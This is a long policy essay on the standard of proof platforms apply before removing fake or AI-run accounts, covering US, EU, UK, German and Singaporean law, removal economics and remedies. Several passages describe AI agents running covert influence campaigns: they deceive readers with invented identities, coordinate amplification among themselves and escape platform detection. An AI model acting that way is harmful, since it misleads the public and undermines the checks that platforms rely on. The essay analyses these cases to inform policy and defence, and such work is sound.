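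Donald Trump sued Twitter, Facebook and YouTube in July 2021 for suspending his accounts after the attack on the US Capitol. A judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022, but all three companies settled in 2025, after Trump had won the presidency again. Meta settled for $25 million, X (formerly Twitter) for about $10 million and YouTube for $24.5 million. No court had ruled for him on the merits, so the companies probably settled more because they feared a sitting president than because they might lose. An ordinary user with a good claim doesn't have that leverage. The cases also didn't involve authenticity, since nobody doubted that the accounts were Trump's.

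The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is a more general risk. In February 2025, it opened an inquiry into platforms that cut off users because of their speech or affiliations, and asked banned users to describe their experiences (FTC, 2025). By August 2026, it was in the final stages of preparing a possible suit against YouTube, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), which cited unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The agency was examining whether YouTube had broken its own policies by banning or demoting content, and whether those policies had deceived people into signing up.

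This theory would let the government hold a platform to its general rules, which individual users can't do. YouTube would presumably raise Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses. The inquiry concerns speech and affiliation, so it is unlikely to cover a network of invented people. It could cover a case like Turning Point Action's, because real supporters of a political group posted the messages. The theory also gives platforms a reason to write vague rules, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one.

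One American suit directly concerned AI-run accounts. Eliza Labs, which makes software for building AI agents, sued X in August 2025 after X suspended the accounts of the company and its founder, Shaw Walters. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) reported Eliza's claims that X had obtained technical information from it, launched copycat products, pressed it to buy a licence for $50,000 a month, and suspended it without warning after it declined. Eliza sued under competition law, where X's motive would have mattered a great deal.

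At the end of December 2025, a federal court in Texas granted Eliza's own motion to dismiss its antitrust claims with prejudice, so Eliza can't bring them again, according to MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025). No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the suit isn't a precedent for either side. But it suggests how a suspension for automation could become a competition case when the platform also sells AI products.

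### What leaving accounts up costs in the United States

Section 230 also protects platforms from most suits over what their users post. No general federal law requires a platform to look for covert networks, so a company that leaves one up risks criticism and congressional hearings more than damages.

Scams are the main exception. In Calise v. Meta, users argued that Meta had broken a promise in its terms to combat fraudulent advertising. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 didn't bar the contract claim. In September 2025 a judge in Oakland ruled that Meta must defend it (Swift, 2025, *Meta must face breach-of-contract claims over Section 230, US judge says*). Contract law has hardly helped suspended users, but it has done more for people who complain that Meta removed too little. Rhode Island has also sued over scam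 ads.

Suits over content left up have become harder to end quickly. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in California v. Meta that a company can't immediately appeal a judge's denial of Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that services will have to fight long and costly cases before they can win. Suits over removed accounts seldom get past the first stage, so the ruling mostly raises the cost of leaving content up.

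In the Weiss case, a California appeals court held in March 2026 that Section 230 protected Google's repeated suspensions of a businessman's financial ads, regardless of the reason. In Goldman's view, a win for the businessman would have created a dilemma. Google could have been liable for removing ads it feared were scams, while courts elsewhere were letting people sue Facebook for running scam ads. Because no moderation system gets every case right, a company would face suits both for ads it wrongly removed and for ads it wrongly left up.

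The Weiss ruling avoids that dilemma by protecting platforms that remove accounts. American law therefore favours removing suspected scammers on weaker evidence. It has little effect on how much evidence platforms need to remove an ordinary suspected fake, and since 2025 they have been under pressure to leave well-known political accounts alone.

### European Union: duties in both directions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) limits how platforms remove accounts and also requires the largest ones to deal with manipulation. When a platform enforces its terms, it must act diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. It must also give a suspended user its reasons, including the facts it relied on, whether it used software and which rule the user broke. A notice that only cites "inauthentic behavior" would probably not meet that requirement.

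Proportionality matters most in the choice of penalty. A platform that could lock an account or ask for a phone number will find it harder to defend an immediate permanent ban on the same evidence. But the DSA doesn't state how likely a violation must be before a platform acts, so a regulator would have to argue from a threshold's results that it was too low.

As an exception, platforms don't have to give reasons for removing spam, meaning deceptive high-volume commercial content. The DSA's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. The exception is sensible because sending explanations to huge numbers of spammers would have little benefit. But the platform decides what counts as spam, so if its software mistakes a real shopkeeper for a spam bot, the same mistake may leave the shopkeeper without an explanation when they need to contest it.

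Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to elections. They must consider deliberate manipulation of the service, including inauthentic use and automated exploitation. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) quotes no threshold for individual accounts and reports that regulators emphasise platform design and large-scale effects over single items. Missing one network of 40 accounts would therefore not break the rule, though repeatedly missing networks that are easy to detect might.

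The European Commission invoked this duty in December 2024, when it opened proceedings against TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. The suspected failings included inadequate protection against coordinated inauthentic manipulation. The Commission was still investigating TikTok's election-related risks a year later, according to Pingen.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking either set of duties. For Meta, which took in $164.5 billion in 2024, the maximum would be almost $10 billion. Users can also claim compensation for losses caused by a breach, so a baker who lost $9,000 in orders to an unlawful suspension could ask a court to award that amount.

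So far the Commission has concentrated on procedure. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't appear to let users explain themselves or submit evidence. That affects people whose accounts are suspected of being fake more than most users, because their defense often depends on facts the platform doesn't have. Someone banned over a photograph can refer to the photograph, but someone banned because of a shared internet connection needs to be able to explain that they live in a dormitory.

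In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for its blue checkmark, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to public data. Anyone could buy the checkmark without meaningful identity checks, so it gave accounts a misleading look of authenticity. None of the three grounds was removing too much or too little.

Researchers' access to X's data could still affect removals. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will speed up researchers' applications for data, provide the data free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public posts. The Commission gave X six months to carry out the plan, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). If X complies, outside researchers will again be able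 to check some of what it claims about covert networks.

Fraud could become the largest cost of leaving accounts up in Europe. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta's staff calculated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. The European Commission had also formally asked Meta how it handles scam ads, and a Commission spokesman said there were doubts about its compliance.

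European law therefore exposes platforms to the same maximum fine for wrongly removing accounts as for wrongly leaving them up. It is likely to affect removal procedures more than the level of proof platforms require, because a regulator can more easily spot a missing appeal form than prove that a 90% threshold should have been 95%.

### Is a bot score an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Even when a contract or consent justifies the decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

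In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the word "decision" in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman might not have been able to get an explanation of the score from either company, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made a decision.

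The reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling fits bot scores well, since the score largely determines whether the platform suspends the account. A platform that both calculates the score and acts on it has a weaker defense than SCHUFA did, because it can't attribute the decision to another company. If the platform buys scores from a vendor, the ruling could make the vendor responsible as well.

Human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Facebook terminates so many accounts in the EU that human review of each one could hardly be more than symbolic either.

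Cases differ on the last condition, a significant effect. Losing an account that provides a person's income would probably qualify, but losing a two-minute-old account with no friends probably wouldn't. Restrictions short of removal can count too. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had made an automated decision when its software misclassified a post about EU plans against child abuse material and limited the reach of its author, the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić. His professional use of the account mattered to the ruling. A request to confirm a phone number almost certainly isn't significant enough, unless the platform suspends everyone who fails.

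Platforms can still act on scores, since they can argue that fraud control is necessary for their contract with users. They must offer a real human review afterwards, which lowers the proof they need before removing an account, as any effective appeal does.

### Germany's hearing rule

In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on claims by two users whose posts Facebook had deleted as hate speech and whose accounts it had temporarily blocked. The court accepted that a private network may ban lawful posts, but said the network needs an objective reason and must try to establish the facts. It also held Facebook's terms invalid because they didn't commit the company to hearing users' side. Facebook had to promise to tell users about a deleted post, at least afterwards. It also had to promise that before blocking an account, it would tell the user, give reasons and reconsider after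 the user had replied.

A hearing before a block would give the operator of a covert network time to move followers to new accounts or delete evidence. The court allowed narrow exceptions if the terms of service define them, and mass-registered accounts or a hostile network in mid-campaign are natural candidates. The case for an exception is much weaker when Facebook suspects an account only because of its internet connection. A hearing is also useful to the platform there, because the user's answer is new evidence.

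The DSA, by contrast, doesn't require a hearing before a restriction begins. Lawyers disagree about whether the German rule still applies alongside it, since the DSA is meant to create uniform rules across the EU. Where the German rule applies, platforms need more evidence to block an account immediately, but not to begin a case.

### United Kingdom: "reasonable grounds to infer"

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce certain kinds of illegal content and to take illegal content down swiftly once they know of it. Section 192 sets out a test, with several parts, for how sure they must be that content is illegal.

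A platform must consider all relevant information that is reasonably available to it. What counts as reasonably available depends on the platform's size and capacity, and on whether people, software or both make the judgement. A large company can't judge a post on its text alone if it can reasonably check login records, while a small forum may have only the text.

The platform then asks whether it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of a criminal offence is present, including the mental element, such as an intention to deceive. This standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. The Act gives no percentage, and a platform may have reasonable grounds even when the probability of an offence is below 50%, since the same facts can reasonably support two competing inferences.

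The content isn't illegal for this purpose if the platform has reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. The platform only has to consider defences that the available information suggests.

When a bot or other automated tool generates content, the platform applies the test to the conduct and state of mind of a person who may be assumed to control the tool. It doesn't have to identify that person or decide whether software can intend anything. The test is harder to apply when the controller didn't choose the words. An operator who tells a language model only to gain followers may not have intended the lie it then posts, and without that intention an element of the offence could be missing.

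If a platform has reasonable grounds to treat content as illegal, it must do so. The same threshold both permits and requires action. A company that waited until it was 95% sure before removing a post would break the law whenever 60% certainty already gave it reasonable grounds.

Foreign interference, an offence under the National Security Act 2023, is one of the crimes that platforms must look for. Suppose thirty invented nurses in Leeds tell readers that polling stations will turn away anyone without a passport. The platform would need reasonable grounds to infer three things:

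- The operators engaged in prohibited conduct. A misrepresentation is enough, and it can concern a person's identity.
- They intended an interference effect, such as manipulating how people take part in an election, or were reckless about causing one.
- The foreign power condition is met. Someone acted for a foreign power and knew or ought to have known it, or intended to benefit one.

The platform could probably establish the false identities, and the posts suggest the intention. The link to a foreign power is much harder to establish, since most of Meta's published attributions don't identify a government as responsible. A platform that was 95% sure of the false identities, 80% sure of the intention and 60% sure of the foreign power would be only about 46% sure of all three, if those judgements were independent. The Act doesn't settle whether that is enough.

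In practice a platform would remove the nurse accounts under its own rules, which don't require it to prove anything about a foreign power. The legal test applies to content rather than accounts, and having a fake account isn't illegal by itself. The regulator, Ofcom, comes closest to a standard for accounts in its code on illegal content, which recommends removing an account if there are reasonable grounds to infer that a banned terrorist organisation runs it.

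The Act offers some protection against excessive removal by requiring platforms to have particular regard to freedom of expression and to run a complaints procedure that covers suspensions. But the maximum fine, £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, seems more likely for a company that left terrorist videos up than for one that suspended too many anonymous accounts. The internet lawyer Graham Smith, a persistent critic of the Act, argues that platforms judge posts without the context a court would have and will therefore remove lawful ones. Supporters can answer that platforms almost never get court-quality evidence, so waiting for it would leave most illegal content up. British law lowers the threshold of proof for content that might be criminal.

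### Singapore: suspicion is enough

Under Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021, the Minister for Home Affairs can have an account restriction direction issued, which orders a service to stop specified accounts from reaching people in Singapore. The minister must suspect or have reason to believe that someone is carrying out online communications activity on behalf of a foreign principal, and must think that a direction is in the public interest.

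Because the conditions are joined by "or", meeting the first is enough, and suspicion alone meets it. The accounts don't have to be fake or the posts false. X's rule against accounts that a suspended person "may be operating" sets a similarly low standard of proof, but X can only suspend people from X, while the minister can act across several services at once.

The government first used these directions in July 2024, when it ordered five services to block 95 accounts that it linked to a network around Guo Wengui, a self-exiled Chinese businessman. The ministry said that in a few weeks the network had posted more than 120 videos and other items about Singapore's change of prime minister. Users in other countries could still see the accounts.

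In Singapore, a platform that receives a government direction takes no legal risk by obeying it and commits an offence by refusing, so the platform's own view of the evidence hardly matters. Account holders can ask the minister to reconsider and then appeal to a tribunal led by a judge, but ordinary courts can review only whether the government followed procedure. Of the four legal systems, Singapore's requires the least evidence, and account holders bear almost all the risk of a mistake.

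### Making the platform check identity instead

Taiwan requires large platforms to verify their advertisers' identities. According to Reuters, Meta's staff wrote that the company would face a $180,000 fine for every unverified scam ad, and they calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan. Meta then verified its advertisers there. Under such a rule, a platform that hasn't checked an advertiser can't excuse itself by saying it was only 80% sure of fraud.

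Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96%. Meta measured a drop of up to 29% in its own tests in markets with mandatory verification. Taiwan had also introduced its own scanning software and a portal for public reports, so verification may explain only part of the 96% drop. Meta's documents also show that its system displayed the blocked ads more often in other countries, which moved some of the harm abroad. Extending the rule from advertisers to every account would have much greater drawbacks, since people who post anonymously for good reasons would have to identify themselves.

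### The written standards compared

Only the British and Singaporean laws state how strongly someone must believe that an account or its content is unlawful. The American and EU rules mostly regulate who may decide and what they owe the user afterwards.

| Rule | What someone must show | How sure they must be | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 230, publisher provision | Someone else provided the content | No standard for the violation | The platform |
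| US, Section 230, good-faith provision | The platform considered the material objectionable | It acted in good faith | The platform |
| EU, Digital Services Act | The user broke the terms and the penalty is proportionate | No level stated; the platform must be diligent and objective | The platform |
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | An exception applies, usually with human review on request | No level stated | The platform's software |
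| Germany, 2021 ruling | An objective reason, normally after hearing the user | No level stated; the platform must try to establish the facts | The platform |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Every element of an offence, with no apparent defence | Reasonable grounds to infer | The platform |
| Singapore, foreign interference law | Online activity for a foreign principal, and a public interest in acting | Suspicion or reason to believe | The Minister for Home Affairs |

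## Whether these standards suit cheap AI-run operations

Platforms wrote most of their rules when someone who wanted forty active fake profiles needed staff to write the posts. One person can now hand that work to AI models, so a platform may have less evidence about each account and less time to gather it.

### Meta's case that its methods still work

Meta reported in its August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* that all twelve covert networks it described used generative AI. A year earlier, only the best-resourced operators had used it, and only occasionally. The Russian network behind the International Burke Institute created what Meta calls "full-stack synthetic personas", using AI to generate photographs, videos, biographies and research articles for the same invented people.

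Meta still concludes that looking at behavior works, because its investigators found the networks through behavior, technical traces and links between accounts. This is plausible because AI mainly weakens evidence from the text itself. Meta also found that scammers use AI to make profiles and lures but still have trouble laundering money and setting up companies that can take payments.

A takedown report contains only the networks that the company caught. If Meta had found 12 AI-using networks through their behavior, it would have published the same 12 cases whether 15 or 120 such networks had been active, although it would have caught 80% of them in the first scenario and 10% in the second. The Burke Institute network is also a poor example of detection by behavior, because Meta found it after reviewing information from OpenAI.

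The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that AI has made repetitive posting less useful for exposing bot farms. It cites a study in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases examined. That is a good reason not to rely on the text of posts, but it has no bearing on device or registration data, which Meta relies on most.

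Meta can also catch a network late. The 35 accounts run from Iran that posed as Americans had about 79,400 Instagram followers when Meta removed them. Meta expects its advantage to shrink as AI agents improve, but wrote in August that it had not yet seen attackers use such agents extensively.

### Operations that came to light another way

Operations that outsiders exposed, or that their operators admitted, are better evidence of what platforms miss.

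From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones, and that no user had said they suspected AI. The moderators found out when the researchers told them in March 2025.

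Reddit banned the accounts and said it had already detected many of them. Its software still missed enough for the researchers to finish their experiment, though they later decided not to publish the results.

The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it. If so, the accounts were not strictly AI-run, and a check that a human was present would have cleared them. The researchers deceived readers by inventing identities, which are hard to verify on a site where most people are anonymous.

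In September 2026, The New York Times described campaigns in which AI agents did most of the work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms used Chinese AI models that anyone can download. Hundreds of agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and posted about politics. US officials said this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

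Meta had probably already removed the Iranian accounts. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) describes a campaign that posed as ordinary people in big American cities, posted memes critical of Republicans, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers. These details match the network of 35 accounts in Meta's report. Meta said that AI had generated some of the content, but not that agents ran the accounts. It may not have known, and it didn't need to, because the fake American identities already broke its rules.

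One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents commented on posts about Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, called this defensive research and acknowledged that the firm should have told the platforms. He said IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the comments had little success. Meta said it had detected and removed most of the accounts, but the exact share and how long the accounts had been active are unclear, so the case can't show whether Meta was fast enough.

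Other operations became public through leaks, journalists and campaigners. Leaked documents covered in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was building AI influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The newspaper Haaretz exposed a network aimed at Israeli voters. The network imitated popular Facebook groups, including a recipe group called "Mothers Cook Together" that had thousands of members, as Levaton reported in *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media*.

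Platforms can also leave accounts up after someone reports them. Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns* describes an Iranian-run fan group for an Israeli lawmaker that stayed online even though the watchdog FakeReporter repeatedly alerted Meta. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because Meta either doubted the watchdog's evidence or didn't act on it.

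Researchers can measure how much fake activity platforms miss by buying some themselves. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, paid for fake comments on advertisements and counted them after 72 hours. It found 340% of the expected number on Instagram, about 25% on X and 21% on YouTube, while Facebook and TikTok resisted better. The low figures are ambiguous because the platform may have removed the comments or the seller may never have posted them. This ambiguity doesn't affect the Instagram result. People or simple scripts could have posted thousands of comments, so the test is better evidence of how long bought activity survives than of AI use.

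### Three mass removals

Most cheap automation is meant to make money. In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that had automated their replies with chatbots. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports Bier's explanation that most of the accounts posted supposed expertise about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotion from AI companies.

X needed to prove very little. Its automation rules ban AI-powered reply bots that lack prior approval, so the company didn't have to show a false identity or a common operator. But it did have to tell bots from people who paste in a chatbot's answers, and it hasn't explained how. During the campaign, one user reported receiving a spam notice and getting the account back about 12 hours after requesting a review. One complaint isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but if 99% of the removals were correct,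 X removed 420 accounts by mistake.

Meta had stronger evidence against the network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that it removed for gift-card fraud. The network filled Facebook groups with AI-generated images, told people who responded that they had won a prize, then asked them for a fee. The accounts appeared to come from many countries, but a few devices connected to a disproportionate share of them. Many posts also contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

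The codes alone would have been risky evidence, because a genuine user who copies a post may copy its code too. Shared devices don't have that problem. A computer in an internet café could explain why some accounts share a device, but it could hardly explain a network of this size that also shares a coding system. As Meta's general argument would predict, AI had made the images easy to produce but had not made devices plentiful. Meta also had to rely on its own evidence, since many people took the posts for ordinary junk and had no reason to report them.

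### Accounts that have done almost nothing

The third removal, of about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, is the hardest to judge. Meta relied on oddities at registration and on names that a program had apparently generated. These are good evidence of how the accounts were created, but much weaker evidence of what anyone meant to do with them.

Meta removed the accounts under its fraud rules, although it reported no fraud by them. A rule against mass registration, like TikTok's ban on using automation to register accounts in bulk, would fit the evidence better. Meta would then have to prove only that a program had created the accounts, without establishing their purpose.

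The cost formula supports acting on fairly weak evidence here, because nobody loses much when a platform closes an account with no friends, posts or messages. But an account that never posts may still be in use, like some that X wrongly suspended in the spring. A platform can see logins and saved posts, so it can separate unused accounts from those that people use without posting before it applies the lower standard.

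A platform can also check a sample. If staff examine 300 randomly chosen accounts from the batch and find none that belongs to a genuine person, they can be 95% confident that genuine accounts make up less than about 1% of the batch. (The general rule is 3 divided by the sample size.) In a batch of 575,000, 1% would still be 5,750 people. To lower the limit to 0.1%, or 575 people, staff would have to examine about 3,000 accounts without finding a genuine one. That would take a small team a few weeks, which is acceptable because removing dormant accounts isn't urgent.

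Locking the accounts would need even less proof than closing them. A lock does no harm while nobody uses the account, and a returning owner could remove it by passing a challenge. Accounts that nobody claims would become more suspicious over time. An operator who still controls the phone numbers could also pass the challenge, but would have to do it for each account. Some real people come back after years, so the platform should keep the data for a long time before deleting it.

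### When agents coordinate by themselves

An operator who gives each account its own agent may no longer need to plan the campaign. AI CERTs, a certification company, describes a simulation by University of Southern California researchers in which a group of agents, told only to support a candidate, developed a strategy and worked out how to amplify one another.

Platforms' rules still cover such accounts, because one person deployed them all and is their common controller. The accounts leave less evidence of that control, since they may have no shared script or posting schedule, and no staff who could leak documents. However, agents that promote one another have to like, repost or reply to one another's posts, and reposts were the most useful single behavior when Iannucci and colleagues tested methods for finding coordinated groups. The simulation can't show how visible this mutual promotion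 would be on a real network, where millions of genuine users also repost each other.

AI may also make unrelated accounts look connected. Two shopkeepers who give the same model similar instructions could get similar posts. Matching text used to be evidence of a common author, but it may now mean only that the accounts used the same model.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) note in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika, that researchers had expected AI to produce more sophisticated and deceptive campaigns. The cases so far show increases in speed and volume more clearly than improvements in quality. A standard of proof for AI-run accounts therefore has to work at high volume and speed.

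### What a day of delay is worth

Suppose an operator pays a dollar for an account that posts 40 times a day. If the platform removes the account after half a day, the account will have posted 20 times, at 5 cents per post. If the platform waits five days to be more certain, the account will have posted 200 times, at half a cent per post. In this example, waiting for more proof cuts the operator's cost per post to a tenth.

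These figures are illustrative. In general, if an account costs a, posts r times a day and survives for t days, and each post costs m to generate, then

cost per post = a / (r × t) + m

The table leaves out m, which is often a small fraction of a cent.

| Cost of a working account | Removed after five days | Removed after half a day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.05 cents per post | 0.5 cents per post |
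| $1 | 0.5 cents per post | 5 cents per post |
| $10 | 5 cents per post | 50 cents per post |

Real prices for simple accounts are probably nearer the top of the table. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what sellers charge for the text-message verification that a new account usually needs. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok. These prices cover only the verification. An account with a profile, some history and an internet connection that doesn't look suspicious costs more.

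Many purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At $0.08 per attempt, with no refunds, a verified account costs about 38 cents at a 21% success rate and about 9 cents at 90%. IntelEye's experience was worse. If only 1,000 of its 10,000 accounts worked, each working account cost ten times the purchase price.

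Whether fast removal can drive operators out of business depends on what a post is worth to them. Suppose an account posts every 36 minutes, and each post earns 1 cent and costs 0.1 cents to generate. A $1 account then has to survive for about 2.8 days to pay for itself, while a 10-cent account needs about 7 hours. Bier says X now takes 12 to 18 hours to counter a new spam technique that would once have lasted for months. At that speed, an operator would lose money on $1 accounts but still make some on 10-cent accounts. Meta often removes crude fakes within minutes, according to testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, so they would have posted at most once, too little to recover even 10 cents.

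The formula also implies that making accounts ten times as expensive raises the cost per post as much as removing them ten times sooner, and it requires no proof against anyone. Verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $0.26 in the United States, a difference the Cambridge team attributes to SIM card prices and photo ID rules. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to legislate against SIM farms, which use thousands of cards to verify accounts in bulk. National rules have a limited effect, however, because an account registered where verification is cheap can post about another country's politics. Expensive SIM cards also burden poorer genuine users.

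A cheap post may also achieve nothing. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can make influence campaigns larger and better, but finds it unclear whether they change public opinion. If hardly anyone sees a network's posts, the operator gains very little when a platform waits four days for better evidence. Waiting can also help investigators find more of the network. If they remove ten accounts immediately, the operator may rebuild from thirty others they haven't found. Speed matters most for spam and scams, where each post has a small chance of earning money.

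### One finding for a whole network

Platforms could establish once, on strong evidence, that one team runs a group of accounts, and then act on every account they can tie to the group, instead of proving each case separately. This suits AI-run accounts because each may look harmless alone. Platforms already take down networks this way, but here they would apply the approach to much larger groups with much less investigation.

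The platform would still have to prove both that the network exists and that a given account belongs to it. Suppose investigators are 98% sure that a network exists, and each of 200 accounts has a 90% chance of belonging to it if it does. Each account then has about an 88% chance of belonging to a real network. Even if the network is real, about 20 of the 200 accounts would belong to bystanders. More evidence that the network exists can't make up for weak evidence linking individual accounts to it.

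Mistakes would also come in batches. In the 2% of cases where the network doesn't exist, all 200 removals would be wrong, and the people affected might all belong to one union or diaspora group. So if one account holder appeals with an innocent explanation for the shared evidence, the platform should reopen every case that depends on it. X did something close to this in March, when it traced a wave of suspensions to one bug and restored the accounts together.

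A single investigation can also speed up later removals. After Meta removed accounts that belonged to a terrorist organisation active in Syria and Iraq, it built software to look only for that group's return, and reports that the software caught many of its new accounts. Such software looks for people who are much more likely than average to break the rules, so a match is stronger evidence than one from a general spam filter. But the evidence behind the software goes out of date, and the people who built it may have moved on to another case. A journalist who reposts the group's material to report on it may also resemble a returning member.

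### Limit first, decide later

A platform can also act at once on weaker evidence if the action is mild and temporary. Suppose 100 accounts are each 80% likely to be fake, and investigators need four more days to be sure. If the platform does nothing, the 80 fakes will publish 12,800 more posts at 40 a day each. If it limits all 100 accounts to two posts a day, the fakes will publish 640. The 20 genuine users can still read, reply to messages and post twice a day. Removing all 100 accounts immediately would stop those 640 posts but would also wrongly remove the 20 genuine users.

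Provisional limits apply the ladder of milder and harsher measures to the problem of delay, and they are probably the most useful of these changes for AI-run accounts. They depend on the platform actually reviewing the account. Otherwise a provisional limit becomes a permanent penalty based on weak evidence. A fixed deadline would help, with the limit ending on that date unless the platform has decided against the account.

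Operators could then try to create more cases than staff can review before the deadline. In April, X was suspending roughly 300,000 accounts a day. If a tenth of them each needed five minutes of human review, the work would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. A platform could let software lift most limits, for instance after an account passes a challenge, and reserve human review for accounts whose owners object.

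According to Okoth (2026), in *80% of Crypto Is Bots*, X planned to lock accounts automatically when they first post about cryptocurrency. A first post is almost no evidence that an account is AI-run, since everyone who posts about the subject has to start somewhere. The lock is defensible only if a genuine user can remove it within a minute or so. A similar rule for a political subject would be much harder to defend, because even a short lock could keep someone out of a debate on the day it mattered.

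### Proof of a person

Human verification moves the burden of proof to the account holder. Reddit's 2026 check does this only for accounts that look automated, and the platform can add the result to its other evidence. A check that everybody has to pass can create a market for ways around it. Text-message codes were supposed to confirm that a person was setting up the account, but the Cambridge index shows that they now sell for a few cents.

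Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a stronger form, personhood credentials, in 2024. A trusted issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing their name. Each website gets a different pseudonym for the holder, so it can recognise them when they return, but two websites can't combine their records.

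An operator can now replace an account for cents, so each removal prevents little. If each person had only one credential, a ban would last, and the platform could allow ten accounts per credential to keep a rule like X's. But a genuine user banned by mistake could not open another account either. Both harms in the formula would therefore rise, and the platform might need more proof than before.

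Neither system shows who writes the posts, and neither does X's selfie check. People who need money may also rent out their credentials. The Zurich researchers could have passed every check in person. Verification also excludes some people who lack documents or a recent phone, or who wouldn't trust their government to issue credentials. It is better at limiting how many accounts one operator can run than at proving that any one account is authentic.

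### Mandatory labels

If every AI-run account had to carry a label, a platform could act against an unlabelled one without proving that it deceived anybody or worked with others. X and Reddit already require something like this for automated accounts. Honest operators would also benefit, because they would know their labelled bots were within the rules and software could leave those bots alone.

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but an operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. It covers accounts where substantially all the posts come from software. The law puts no duty on platforms, and it requires proof of intent to deceive, which a simple labelling rule would not.

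Covert operators won't label themselves, so the platform would still have to prove that AI runs the account. The tests of text detectors showed that this can be harder to prove than a false identity. The rule would also catch borderline cases. Someone who approves each draft in two seconds is reviewing it, but perhaps not much, and a disabled user who dictates to an AI assistant may look like a bot to software that tracks how posts are made.

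Labels can mislead readers too. The Cambridge team recommends showing an account's country of origin, as X now does, but notes that many sellers offer ways around it. Readers might likewise be more inclined to assume that an AI-run account without a label is run by a person. A labelling rule would work best as an additional ground for removal when the platform can see the automation directly, such as when posts arrive through its own programming interface.

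### Tips from AI developers

AI companies can see operators using their models before any post appears. DiResta describes Iranian state propagandists using Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova using it to produce articles. A platform that received such information could start with a much better idea of where to look.

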